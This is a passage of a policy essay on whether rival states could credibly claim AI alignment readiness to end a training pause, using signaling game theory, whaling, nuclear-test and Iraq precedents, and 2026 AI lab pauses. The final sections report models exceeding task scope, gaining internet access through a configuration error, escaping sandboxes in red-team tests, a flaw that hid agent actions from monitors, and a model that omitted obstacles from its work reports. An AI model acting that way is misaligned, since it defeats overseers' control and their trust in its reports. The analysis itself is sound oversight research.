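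$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 15\% = 7.2\%$$

That is above the 5.9% threshold, so the rival refuses. If the methods are ready, the eager state loses 18 units from the refusal and the rival loses 3.3. The rival can't avoid these losses by trusting the claim, because an unready state would then gain 5 units by lying.

A rival that doesn't believe the claim may still agree to a restart. If it had started out thinking readiness was 80% likely, its average estimate of the risk would have been 4.6%, and it would have agreed. (The break-even probability of readiness is about 70%.) But it would have agreed without hearing the claim, and one time in five it would have accepted a restart with a 15% risk. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, makes a similar point about war, arguing that the conditions he identifies are necessary but not sufficient for conflict.

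Now suppose that resuming with unready methods carries a 30% risk, which is above the eager state's threshold of 20%. The eager state would then lose by resuming unready, so it claims readiness only if its methods are ready. The rival can believe the claim and agree to resume because both states want to avoid resuming with unready methods. Once the risk passes 20%, the claim becomes more useful as the unready methods become less safe.

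*Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), retells the philosopher David Lewis's example of signaling between people with fully shared interests. In the American story of Paul Revere's ride, the sexton of a Boston church shows one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. Revere can trust the lanterns because the sexton gains nothing by misleading him. Yet even in such a game, the sender could signal at random and the listener could ignore every signal, and neither would gain by changing their behavior alone. Shared interests therefore make belief reasonable but don't guarantee it. A government that had decided to ignore everything its rival said about alignment might never discover that some of it was sincere.

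The 30% case also depends on how sure the rival is that an unready state would stay silent. Let $h$ be the probability that an unready state claims readiness anyway. After hearing a claim, the rival's estimate of the risk is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4h \times 30\%}{0.6 + 0.4h}$$

If an unready state would never claim to be ready ($h = 0$), this is 2%. If there is a 25% chance that it would, this rises to 6%, and the rival refuses again. So a chance of about one in four is enough to make the claim useless.

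The rival could have at least two reasons to reject the claim. The eager state may accept more risk than its rival supposes. If it were losing more than 10 units from the pause, its threshold would rise above 30% and it would claim readiness whether or not its methods were ready. The state may also make a false claim in good faith. If governments would wrongly judge unready methods to be ready a quarter of the time, even a completely honest government would be refused in this example.

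### How precise a claim can be

Real claims about alignment would probably be matters of degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased speaker can convey, at most, which of several ranges a quantity falls in. The standard version of the model has a formula for the number of ranges.

Let alignment progress be a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to raise the training cap to a level that matches $t$. The sender wants it slightly higher, at $t + b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level it wanted. (This bias is measured on the scale of progress, so it isn't the gap between two consent thresholds.)

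Exact reports can't survive in this game. With $b = 0.1$, a state whose true progress was 0.5 would report 0.6 if its rival took the figure at face value. A rival that expected this would subtract 0.1, which would give the state a reason to add more. The sender can, however, use $N$ distinct messages, each standing for a range, provided that

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

For $b = 0.1$ and two messages, the left side is 0.4, so two are possible. For three it is 1.2, so three are not. The two messages amount to "low" and "high", and the cut between them falls at

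$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2b = 0.3$$

The receiver responds to each message by setting the cap at the middle of the range of progress that the message covers, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A state with progress of exactly 0.3 wants a cap of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A state at 0.2 wants a cap of 0.3, so it admits low progress, because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65. No state gains by misreporting whether its progress is low or high.

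With $b = 0.25$, even two messages make the left side exactly 1, so the condition fails and talk conveys no information. A scale with ten grades would require a bias below 1/180, or about 0.006. If a plan raises a cap in many small steps, states could therefore use bare statements to settle each step only if they already wanted almost the same thing.

In the two-message case, a message of "low" readiness is also more precise than one of "high" readiness, because "low" covers three tenths of the scale and "high" covers seven tenths. This fits the common intuition that a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more attention. An eager state that admitted its methods were unready would be more believable than one that called them ready.

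This all assumes that both sides know the bias. A government would have to guess its rival's bias, which is likely to make it more suspicious. Alignment progress may also have several dimensions, and two states could disagree about some but not others. Crawford and Sobel's numbers are therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly messages lose precision as interests diverge.

### Why a reluctant state's warnings fail too

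A state that opposes resumption has the same difficulty when it claims that resuming is unsafe. Suppose the reluctant state's scientists have studied the eager state's methods and know whether those methods contain a serious flaw. The risk of resuming is 25% with the flaw and 7% without it. The eager state, which doesn't know, thinks a flaw is 30% likely.

The reluctant state's threshold is 5.9%, so it wants to keep the pause in both cases and will report a flaw in both. The eager state therefore disregards the report and sticks with its average estimate:

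$$0.7 \times 7\% + 0.3 \times 25\% = 12.4\%$$

That is under its threshold of 20%, so it keeps pressing to resume and may leave the agreement to do so. If the flaw is real, it has ignored a true warning about a risk it would have found unacceptable. Disbelief does more harm here than in the earlier example, where a rival's doubts only prolonged the pause.

The warning would have worked if the risk without a flaw had been 2%. The reluctant state would then have been willing to resume with sound methods, so it would have objected only to a real flaw. A state known to prefer the pause at any level of risk can't warn anyone by words alone, but its agreement to resume would be very persuasive, since it would have no selfish reason to agree.

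Whether a claim is honest can also depend on who hears it. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which one sender addresses two receivers. In some cases the sender would lie to one receiver in private but tells the truth to both in public, because the lie would mislead the other receiver in a way that hurt the sender. Making a readiness claim in public could have this effect if the government's own regulators would relax their precautions on hearing it. In other cases an audience prevents honesty. A government that might privately admit a setback to its rival may be unwilling to do so in front of investors and voters.

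### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

In the laboratory, people are more honest than these models imply. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the secret number. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a set amount, called the bias, which both players knew. No two people played each other more than once.

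In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the message perfectly tracked the secret number, or that the choice perfectly tracked the message. A correlation of 0 means there was no relationship.

| Bias | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: observed | Message and choice: predicted | Message and choice: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
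| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages carried less information as interests diverged, and receivers relied on them less, which was the theory's main prediction. But at the three larger biases, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted them more. Even at the largest bias, where messages should have carried no information, they carried some. Players showed no clear sign of learning to play as the theory predicts, even over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants, so it isn't limited to Californian students.

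Receivers lost points through this extra trust. At the largest bias, they earned 65.8 points on average but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. When a sender reported a 5, the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases. The receivers' trust in these experiments is therefore not a good reason for a government to believe its rival.

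How much of this would carry over to governments depends on why people told the truth. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) had players decide in teams of two and exchange advice on what to do, which revealed their reasoning. In a game where theory predicts that no information gets through, the vast majority of truthful behaviour was also the most profitable choice given what players believed about their opponents, though those beliefs were often wrong by the theory's standards. Honesty in a separate task with no opponent barely predicted honesty in the game, and the researchers found no evidence that concern for the other player mattered.

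If that is right, the extra honesty came mainly from how people guessed at each other's thinking. Governments have analysts who make such guesses carefully for a living, and a false readiness claim could be worth far more to them than the \$10 to \$32 that Cai and Wang's players typically earned. The general pattern, in which talk conveys less as interests diverge, would probably hold for states, but much of the extra honesty would probably disappear. No experiment has tested this on governments, though, and an official who has to sign a false report may be more reluctant to lie than the theory assumes.

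### Reputation when resumption may happen only once

Fearon notes an exception to his argument. If states meet often enough in similar enough situations, a government may tell the truth to protect its reputation.

The earlier example can show how often is enough. Suppose the cap rises in steps, each with the same payoffs as before and an unready risk of 15%, and the rival believes the eager state until it catches it in a lie. After that it refuses every step. An honest state is ready 60% of the time and gains 18 units when it is, so being believed is worth 10.8 units per step. Lying when unready gains 5 units once. Let $\delta$ be the chance that each step is followed by another, and $r$ the chance that a lie comes to light. The expected number of later steps is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so honesty pays when

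$$r \times 10.8 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > 5$$

If every lie is exposed, a state does better by being honest once the chance of another step exceeds about 32%. If only one lie in five is exposed, that chance has to exceed 70%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe ends the series. Exposure may well be rare, because a restart with a 15% risk of catastrophe will usually avoid one and could then look just like a safe restart.

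If resumption happens only once, $\delta$ is zero and the eager state has no reason to protect its reputation. Dividing resumption into steps helps only while both sides expect more steps. If they know which step is last, the rival will reject a bare claim at that step. The eager state then has no reputation worth protecting at the step before, so the rival will reject a bare claim there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. In theory, this doesn't happen if neither side knows which step is last.

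Repetition also fails to keep states honest when one false claim can end the rivalry. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to know each other, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an attack that leaves nobody to retaliate. A false readiness claim would create the same problem if it let a state gain a decisive lead within days, as Forethought fears could happen after a long pause. Reputation would then protect best against lies about small early increases, which do the least damage.

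A government's record in other areas, such as arms control, might make its claim more believable, depending on how similar its rival thinks the situations are. If a state has always declared its missiles accurately, it has shown that it reports honestly on things inspectors can count, but this is weak evidence about how it would report on alignment progress, which they can't measure that way.

Concern for reputation can even make a reluctant state less truthful. Fearon notes that governments sometimes fight so that others won't think them easy to push around, and some explanations of the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam rest on this motive. A state that expected many requests to raise the cap could have a similar reason to dispute the first one, even if it privately accepted that the methods were ready.

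## What happened when earlier pauses and sanctions turned on disputed facts?

The closest evidence on how rivals would treat a readiness claim comes from earlier restrictions whose end depended on a disputed fact. Governments disputed such facts in the cases of whaling, nuclear testing and Iraqi weapons, and in 2026 AI companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume training. These four cases were chosen because they resemble an AI pause, so they can show how such disputes go wrong but not how often they do.

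### The whaling moratorium

The closest precedent for a conditional pause between states is probably the moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which member governments set catch limits, adopted it in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Commercial catch limits fell to zero from the 1985/86 season. The moratorium's text committed the IWC to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice" (quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010). By 1990 at the latest, the IWC had to assess the ban's effect on whale stocks and "consider modification".

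The clause required the Commission to consider a change but not to make one, and it didn't specify how many whales would be enough. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons for the vote. Members could not agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain for the management procedure then in use. Better science could resolve that disagreement, but not their disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

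In 1990 the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee estimated that there were about 760,000 minke whales in Antarctic waters, and supporters of whaling took this as proof that a hunt would be safe. Later surveys found fewer whales, and the committee stopped endorsing the figure. It took a long time to agree on new estimates of about 720,000 for the late 1980s and 515,000 for the following decade or so. Scientists disagreed about whether the population had shrunk or more of the whales had been in the sea ice, where survey ships could not count them. A government could quote whichever number suited its policy without lying.

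To avoid a fight over every estimate, the committee developed the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), a formula that turns survey counts and past catch records into a catch limit. Less certain counts produce a lower limit, and the formula allows no catch from a stock that appears to be below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it on simulated whale populations, including some with deliberately incorrect data. A conditional pause would need a similar rule, because governments can agree on a method before they know which of them the result will favour.

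At the International Whaling Commission's 1992 meeting in Glasgow, 16 of the 28 governments voted to set up a monitoring scheme as the framework for future quotas, and 11 abstained (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Only Norway voted against, because it wanted the whaling moratorium to end immediately. The commission accepted a draft of the catch formula that year (*Resolution 1994-5*, 1994). But in 1993 it put off adopting the finished version, and the chairman of its Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned over governments' treatment of the committee's unanimous advice. After governments accepted the formula in 1994, *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, said the moratorium was perhaps less than a year from ending.

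The moratorium is still in force, and the IWC has never used the RMP to set a commercial catch limit. By the time of its *Annual Report 1999* (1999), the IWC had endorsed the procedure but wanted to finish other work before using it, including a system of inspectors and observers. A compromise plan in 2010 met difficulties over international trade and the catch limits themselves. The International Whaling Commission (2010) reported that one difficulty was how to handle stocks for which the established procedures had not yet produced scientific advice.

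Each of these requirements was reasonable, but together they meant that agreement on the science did not end the pause. Governments that opposed whaling on principle had no reason to hurry the inspection work, since finishing it would have removed an obstacle to whaling.

Their demand for inspection was not just an excuse, though, because the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports for decades. Over 40 years in the Antarctic, it reported 185,778 whales but killed at least 338,336, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell. Soviet inspectors on the ships worked mainly to help the fleets meet their production targets and routinely ignored illegal catches. The cheating continued after 1972 despite international observers on board. Some of these observers came from Japan, which also wanted large catches and had Soviet observers on its own ships. Ivashchenko,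 Clapham and Brownell also found that in the North Pacific, Soviet officials over-reported some species to hide illegal catches of others.

Japanese figures were unreliable too. Before the observer scheme, whalers reported 99.6% of 10,433 male sperm whales as being of legal size, a suspiciously high share. According to *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales* (2016), females longer than 11.5 metres fell to 9.1% of the reported Japanese catch after 1971, when the observers made cheating much harder. The same scheme therefore seems to have restrained one country's whalers more than another's.

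Most of this fraud came before the moratorium, so it wasn't an attempt to end it. But past catches are one of the two inputs to the RMP, and false reports had corrupted the record that scientists were using to judge when whaling could resume. Some scientists at the IWC suspected unreported killing, but none imagined its scale. The fraud became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the biologist Alexey Yablokov revealed it and former colleagues produced the real records, which some had kept at considerable personal risk.

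The states most eager to resume whaling did so without winning the argument. Norway was exempt under the IWC's rules because it had formally objected to the 1982 decision, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the IWC in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation about the moratorium, and resumed in 2006. Japan gave up its own objection under American pressure but kept killing whales under research permits, and in 2019 it left the IWC to hunt commercially in its own waters. These exits did limited harm to other members, because whaling ships don't endanger other countries, and overhunting takes years and eventually shows up in surveys. A state that left an AI pause might endanger everyone, possibly too quickly for the others to respond.

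### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time if the Soviet Union did the same and the two sides made progress on disarmament and a working inspection system. The disputed fact was therefore whether each side could detect cheating by the other.

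American weapons scientists had tried to prevent the halt by claiming technical progress. On 24 June 1957, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills to a 45-minute meeting with Eisenhower, *Time* reported. They told him that with more testing they could develop hydrogen bombs with very little radioactive fallout. Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

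Eisenhower could not easily check this because the scientists came from the laboratory at Livermore, California, which held the data and would design the new bombs. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles heard the same appeal and was not persuaded. According to Herken's notes, Dulles wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to change his position on a test ban.

The claim was half true. Designers could reduce fallout by getting more of a bomb's energy from fusion and less from fission, which produces most of the radioactive debris, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off. The Soviet Tsar Bomba of October 1961 got about 97% of its energy from fusion, making it one of the cleanest bombs ever tested relative to its yield. That yield was about 50 megatons, so the other 3% was still about 1.5 megatons of fission, around 100 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

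The US government considered proving the claim in public. In July 1957 Eisenhower said he would invite other nations to watch a test. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* set out ways for an international group to observe the reduced fallout from one explosion. The government later cancelled the test. Even if it had succeeded, it would have shown only that a single bomb, chosen by the Americans, was fairly clean. Eisenhower had also raised the idea of sharing the technique with the Soviet Union, and Teller asked a presidential aide to tell Eisenhower that this was a bad idea.

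Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried another approach in a July 1958 message (State Department, 1958). They suggested limiting fallout outside the test sites to the equivalent of one megaton of fission a year for each superpower, or banning it completely, which would still permit underground tests. This would have met the public's main objection to testing while leaving the laboratories free to develop new weapons. A state eager to resume AI development might likewise try to base the condition for ending a pause on whichever danger it could most easily reduce.

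Most of the argument in Geneva was about underground tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides agreed that a network of roughly 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. American tests that October then showed that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. In December Teller visited Strauss, who had by then left the Atomic Energy Commission, and told him that the American scientists had misjudged how easily underground tests could be detected. Strauss (1958) wrote in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that Teller was convinced the conference would end in an agreement "to the very serious disadvantage of the United States". Teller directed a weapons laboratory and opposed a ban, so Soviet negotiators had good reason to treat objections like his as a pretext, but he was largely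 right about detection.

Early in 1959, the American physicist Albert Latter worked out that a state could cheat by setting off a bomb in the middle of a very large underground cavity, which would shake the surrounding rock much less than a bomb packed tightly into the ground. He calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Experiments with chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine supported the principle, and a small nuclear test in 1966 showed a reduction by a factor of about 70. At that rate, a five-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons.

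Muffling a large explosion would have required an enormous and probably conspicuous excavation, and nobody has found evidence that the Soviet Union tested secretly during the moratorium. Yet the possibility of secret tests gave opponents of a ban a respectable reason to ask for more inspection. A reluctant state could raise the same objection to almost any alignment test by describing a way to beat it.

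From 1960, the United States secretly ran "hydronuclear" experiments at Los Alamos, which released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. American officials decided that these were too small to count as tests. States in an AI pause could similarly disagree about small training runs.

Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, but promised to give notice before any new test. At a White House meeting in 1960, Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, feared that if the Soviets broke off the talks and declared a moratorium of their own, they could test whenever they liked, while the Americans would have to announce any resumption (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*). Even peaceful preparations were hard to hide in the United States. One planned underground explosion for civilian purposes needed a year of construction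 work and public bids from contractors. Eisenhower worried that announcing it would almost amount to telling the world he had given up on reaching a test ban within a year (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*).

Three years of argument about whether seismology could detect underground nuclear tests did little to determine how the test moratorium ended. Khrushchev told his scientists in July 1961 to prepare for new tests, while negotiations continued in Geneva. Moscow announced the resumption at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. No new finding about detection prompted the Soviet decision, which Moscow blamed on French tests and Western policy over Berlin. The treaty that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in 1963 avoided the dispute over detection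 by leaving underground testing legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself.

### Iraq, where a true denial failed

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. As a permanent member, the United States could block that agreement whether or not Iraq had disarmed.

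Iraq at first concealed much of what it had. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed its banned weapons, and soon afterwards it disbanded the programmes that made them, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement for a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. No inspectors had watched the destruction and the records were poor, so Iraq later had little evidence that the weapons were gone.

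Iraqi officials also denied until the summer of 1995 ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted much more and handed over a large collection of documents. Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but the Belfer Center notes that they kept acting as if they had something to hide.

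Each admission made Iraq's account more accurate, but it also proved that earlier declarations had been false. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that weapons remain, and that a search would find them half the time if they did. After a search finds nothing, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2} \approx 67\%$$

If the inspector decides that Iraqi officials are good at hiding things, so that a search would succeed only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 76%. (These numbers are illustrative.) Iraq's early concealment therefore raised the inspectors' suspicions and also made a search that found nothing less reassuring. An AI developer whose models had already concealed bad behaviour from testers would have much the same difficulty.

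Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the choice that the Iraqi leadership faced between 1991 and 2003. Further revelations made it unlikely that sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. Let $V$ be what a government gains from the end of sanctions and $D$ what it loses by disclosing. If disclosure raises the chance of relief from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the government should disclose only when

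$$(q_1 - q_0)V > D$$

With $V = 100$ and $D = 10$, disclosure has to raise the chance of relief by more than ten percentage points.

American officials gave Iraq reason to think that disclosure would do less to raise its chance of sanctions relief. In May 1991, a few weeks after the Council adopted the resolution, President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam remained in power. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them if Iraq met its weapons obligations. If compliance makes no difference to the outcome, $q_1$ equals $q_0$ and the left side is zero. A government then has no reason to disclose, however much it wants relief. In an AI pause, a state would similarly remove its rival's reason to report problems if it said it would never accept resumption while the rival's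 current government remained in power.

$D$ was probably also substantial. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Hiding things may also have seemed fairly low-risk, since the United States had answered earlier violations only with occasional air strikes, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials. In a talk based on new Iraqi sources, she described disagreements within the state about what to disclose and what to deny. Officials who had spent four years hiding things may have feared the consequences of admitting it, whatever Saddam ordered. A government that ordered its AI laboratories to disclose everything could meet the same resistance, and its rival might mistake their evasions for government policy.

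Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, American-led investigators found no stockpiles, so the declaration had been essentially true. How much American disbelief mattered depends on why the United States invaded, which is still disputed. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and links with terrorists. Two contributors to Duck of Minerva similarly argue that the main aim was to prevent suspected Iraqi nuclear weapons. The other school thinks the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war.

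Iraq is a poor match for a pause between the United States and China because it was a defeated country under sanctions from much stronger ones. But Iraq had to prove a negative, and a state making a readiness claim would have to do the same by showing that its models had no hidden tendency to deceive. A long search that finds nothing can't prove that to a suspicious rival.

### The pauses that AI companies imposed on themselves

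OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. No rival had to agree before they resumed, and both companies stood to gain from training larger models.

| Company | What it held back | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training | After two weeks, in summer |
| OpenAI | Larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra | 28 August, for one large run |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |
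| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | January at the earliest |

(Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.)

OpenAI's summer pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the pause to isolate its training systems, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It restarted the large training run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote the requirements itself, decided that it had met them, and told the public four days later.

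The evidence OpenAI published came largely from its own tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach targets outside its assigned task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyberattack work, compared with 59% for the older model. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was ready for release. They are weaker evidence that the restarted run was safe, because that run was for a future version of Astra that nobody could test yet.

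OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost". Experts had earlier put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at \$4 million to \$15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That amount is very little for a company that by November was raising money at a \$1.25 trillion valuation, but it excludes the cost of the new safeguards and the lost training time.

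OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for alarms during training. It expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but OpenAI's own staff still decide whether the alert is false.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion that August, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. The two companies had no common standard for judging which of them was right.

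OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. News reports at the time, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, linked the decision to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI later described a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was itself confident that it had additional safeguards in place, and that it expected to need more pauses in future, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report.

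To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and reported that it had found no trivial escape route that agents could use without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is better evidence than an assurance alone, since OpenAI looked for failures and admitted finding some. But OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it only on 23 October, too late for outsiders to object before the restart.

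One day before that announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outsiders with access could find problems in the monitoring on which OpenAI's assurances partly relied, though it doesn't show that the October restart was unsafe.

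In late September, OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model that it had planned to sell. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, so it had little to gain from inventing such a fault.

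The admission fits the payoff rule for eager states, since even an eager party has no reason to hide a risk it considers too high for itself. After the July break-in, another model that exceeded its authority could have driven away OpenAI's customers and brought regulation. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by admitting the problem, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. And the company may not have chosen to make the problem public, since the Wall Street Journal reported the story. The episode is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always suppress bad news, but it involved one product update, and a state deciding whether to end a long pause might have much more at stake.

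OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The new model may still be an improvement on the one it replaced, but OpenAI alone decided how much improvement was enough.

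Anthropic's main pause began as a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in a November essay and said it was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

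The halt is only partial, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, although Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he does not present the delay as a step towards a general halt.

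Anthropic will decide when to begin training the new model, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company says that it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The count reflects effort, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the systems are without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain.

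Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't even confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see training start. It does accept that the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is evidence that a delay took place, but not that the new model will be safe to train. METR, an outside organisation, agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, so it may be able to comment on the restart, but Anthropic has not given it a veto.

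As of early December 2026, OpenAI is training frontier models again and Anthropic's next pretraining run is still on hold. Neither company has announced a general halt. A laboratory that stops alone risks falling behind without making the world much safer, so a report summarised by Fudan University argues that laboratories in several countries should pause at the same time, provided someone can verify it.

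On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a shared capability ceiling and on what each must demonstrate before exceeding it, such as a better way of monitoring models. He suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that laboratories use different data, and that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code that its rivals cannot see.

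## How well can tests of AI models expose a false claim?

A rival that ignores a state's words can still learn from a test result if unready states fail the test more often than ready ones. How much it learns depends on the pass rates of ready and unready states. Nobody has measured either rate for a test that could end a pause, but experiments since 2025 have shown how often auditors miss flaws in today's models.

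### What a test result is worth

In the earlier example, the risk of resuming is 2% if the methods are ready and 15% if they aren't. The rival thinks they are 60% likely to be ready, so without a test it estimates the risk at 7.2%, above its 5.9% threshold, and refuses.

Now suppose there is a test that 80% of ready states and 20% of unready states would pass. After a pass, the rival's estimate of the risk is

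$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 15\%}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 3.9\%$$

That is below its threshold, so it consents. The test is still fairly crude. One in seven states that pass is unready, and more than a quarter of those that fail are ready. After a failure, the estimated risk is 11.5%, which the eager state would accept and its rival would not. The eager state would therefore have a reason to dispute the result and would sometimes be right to do so.

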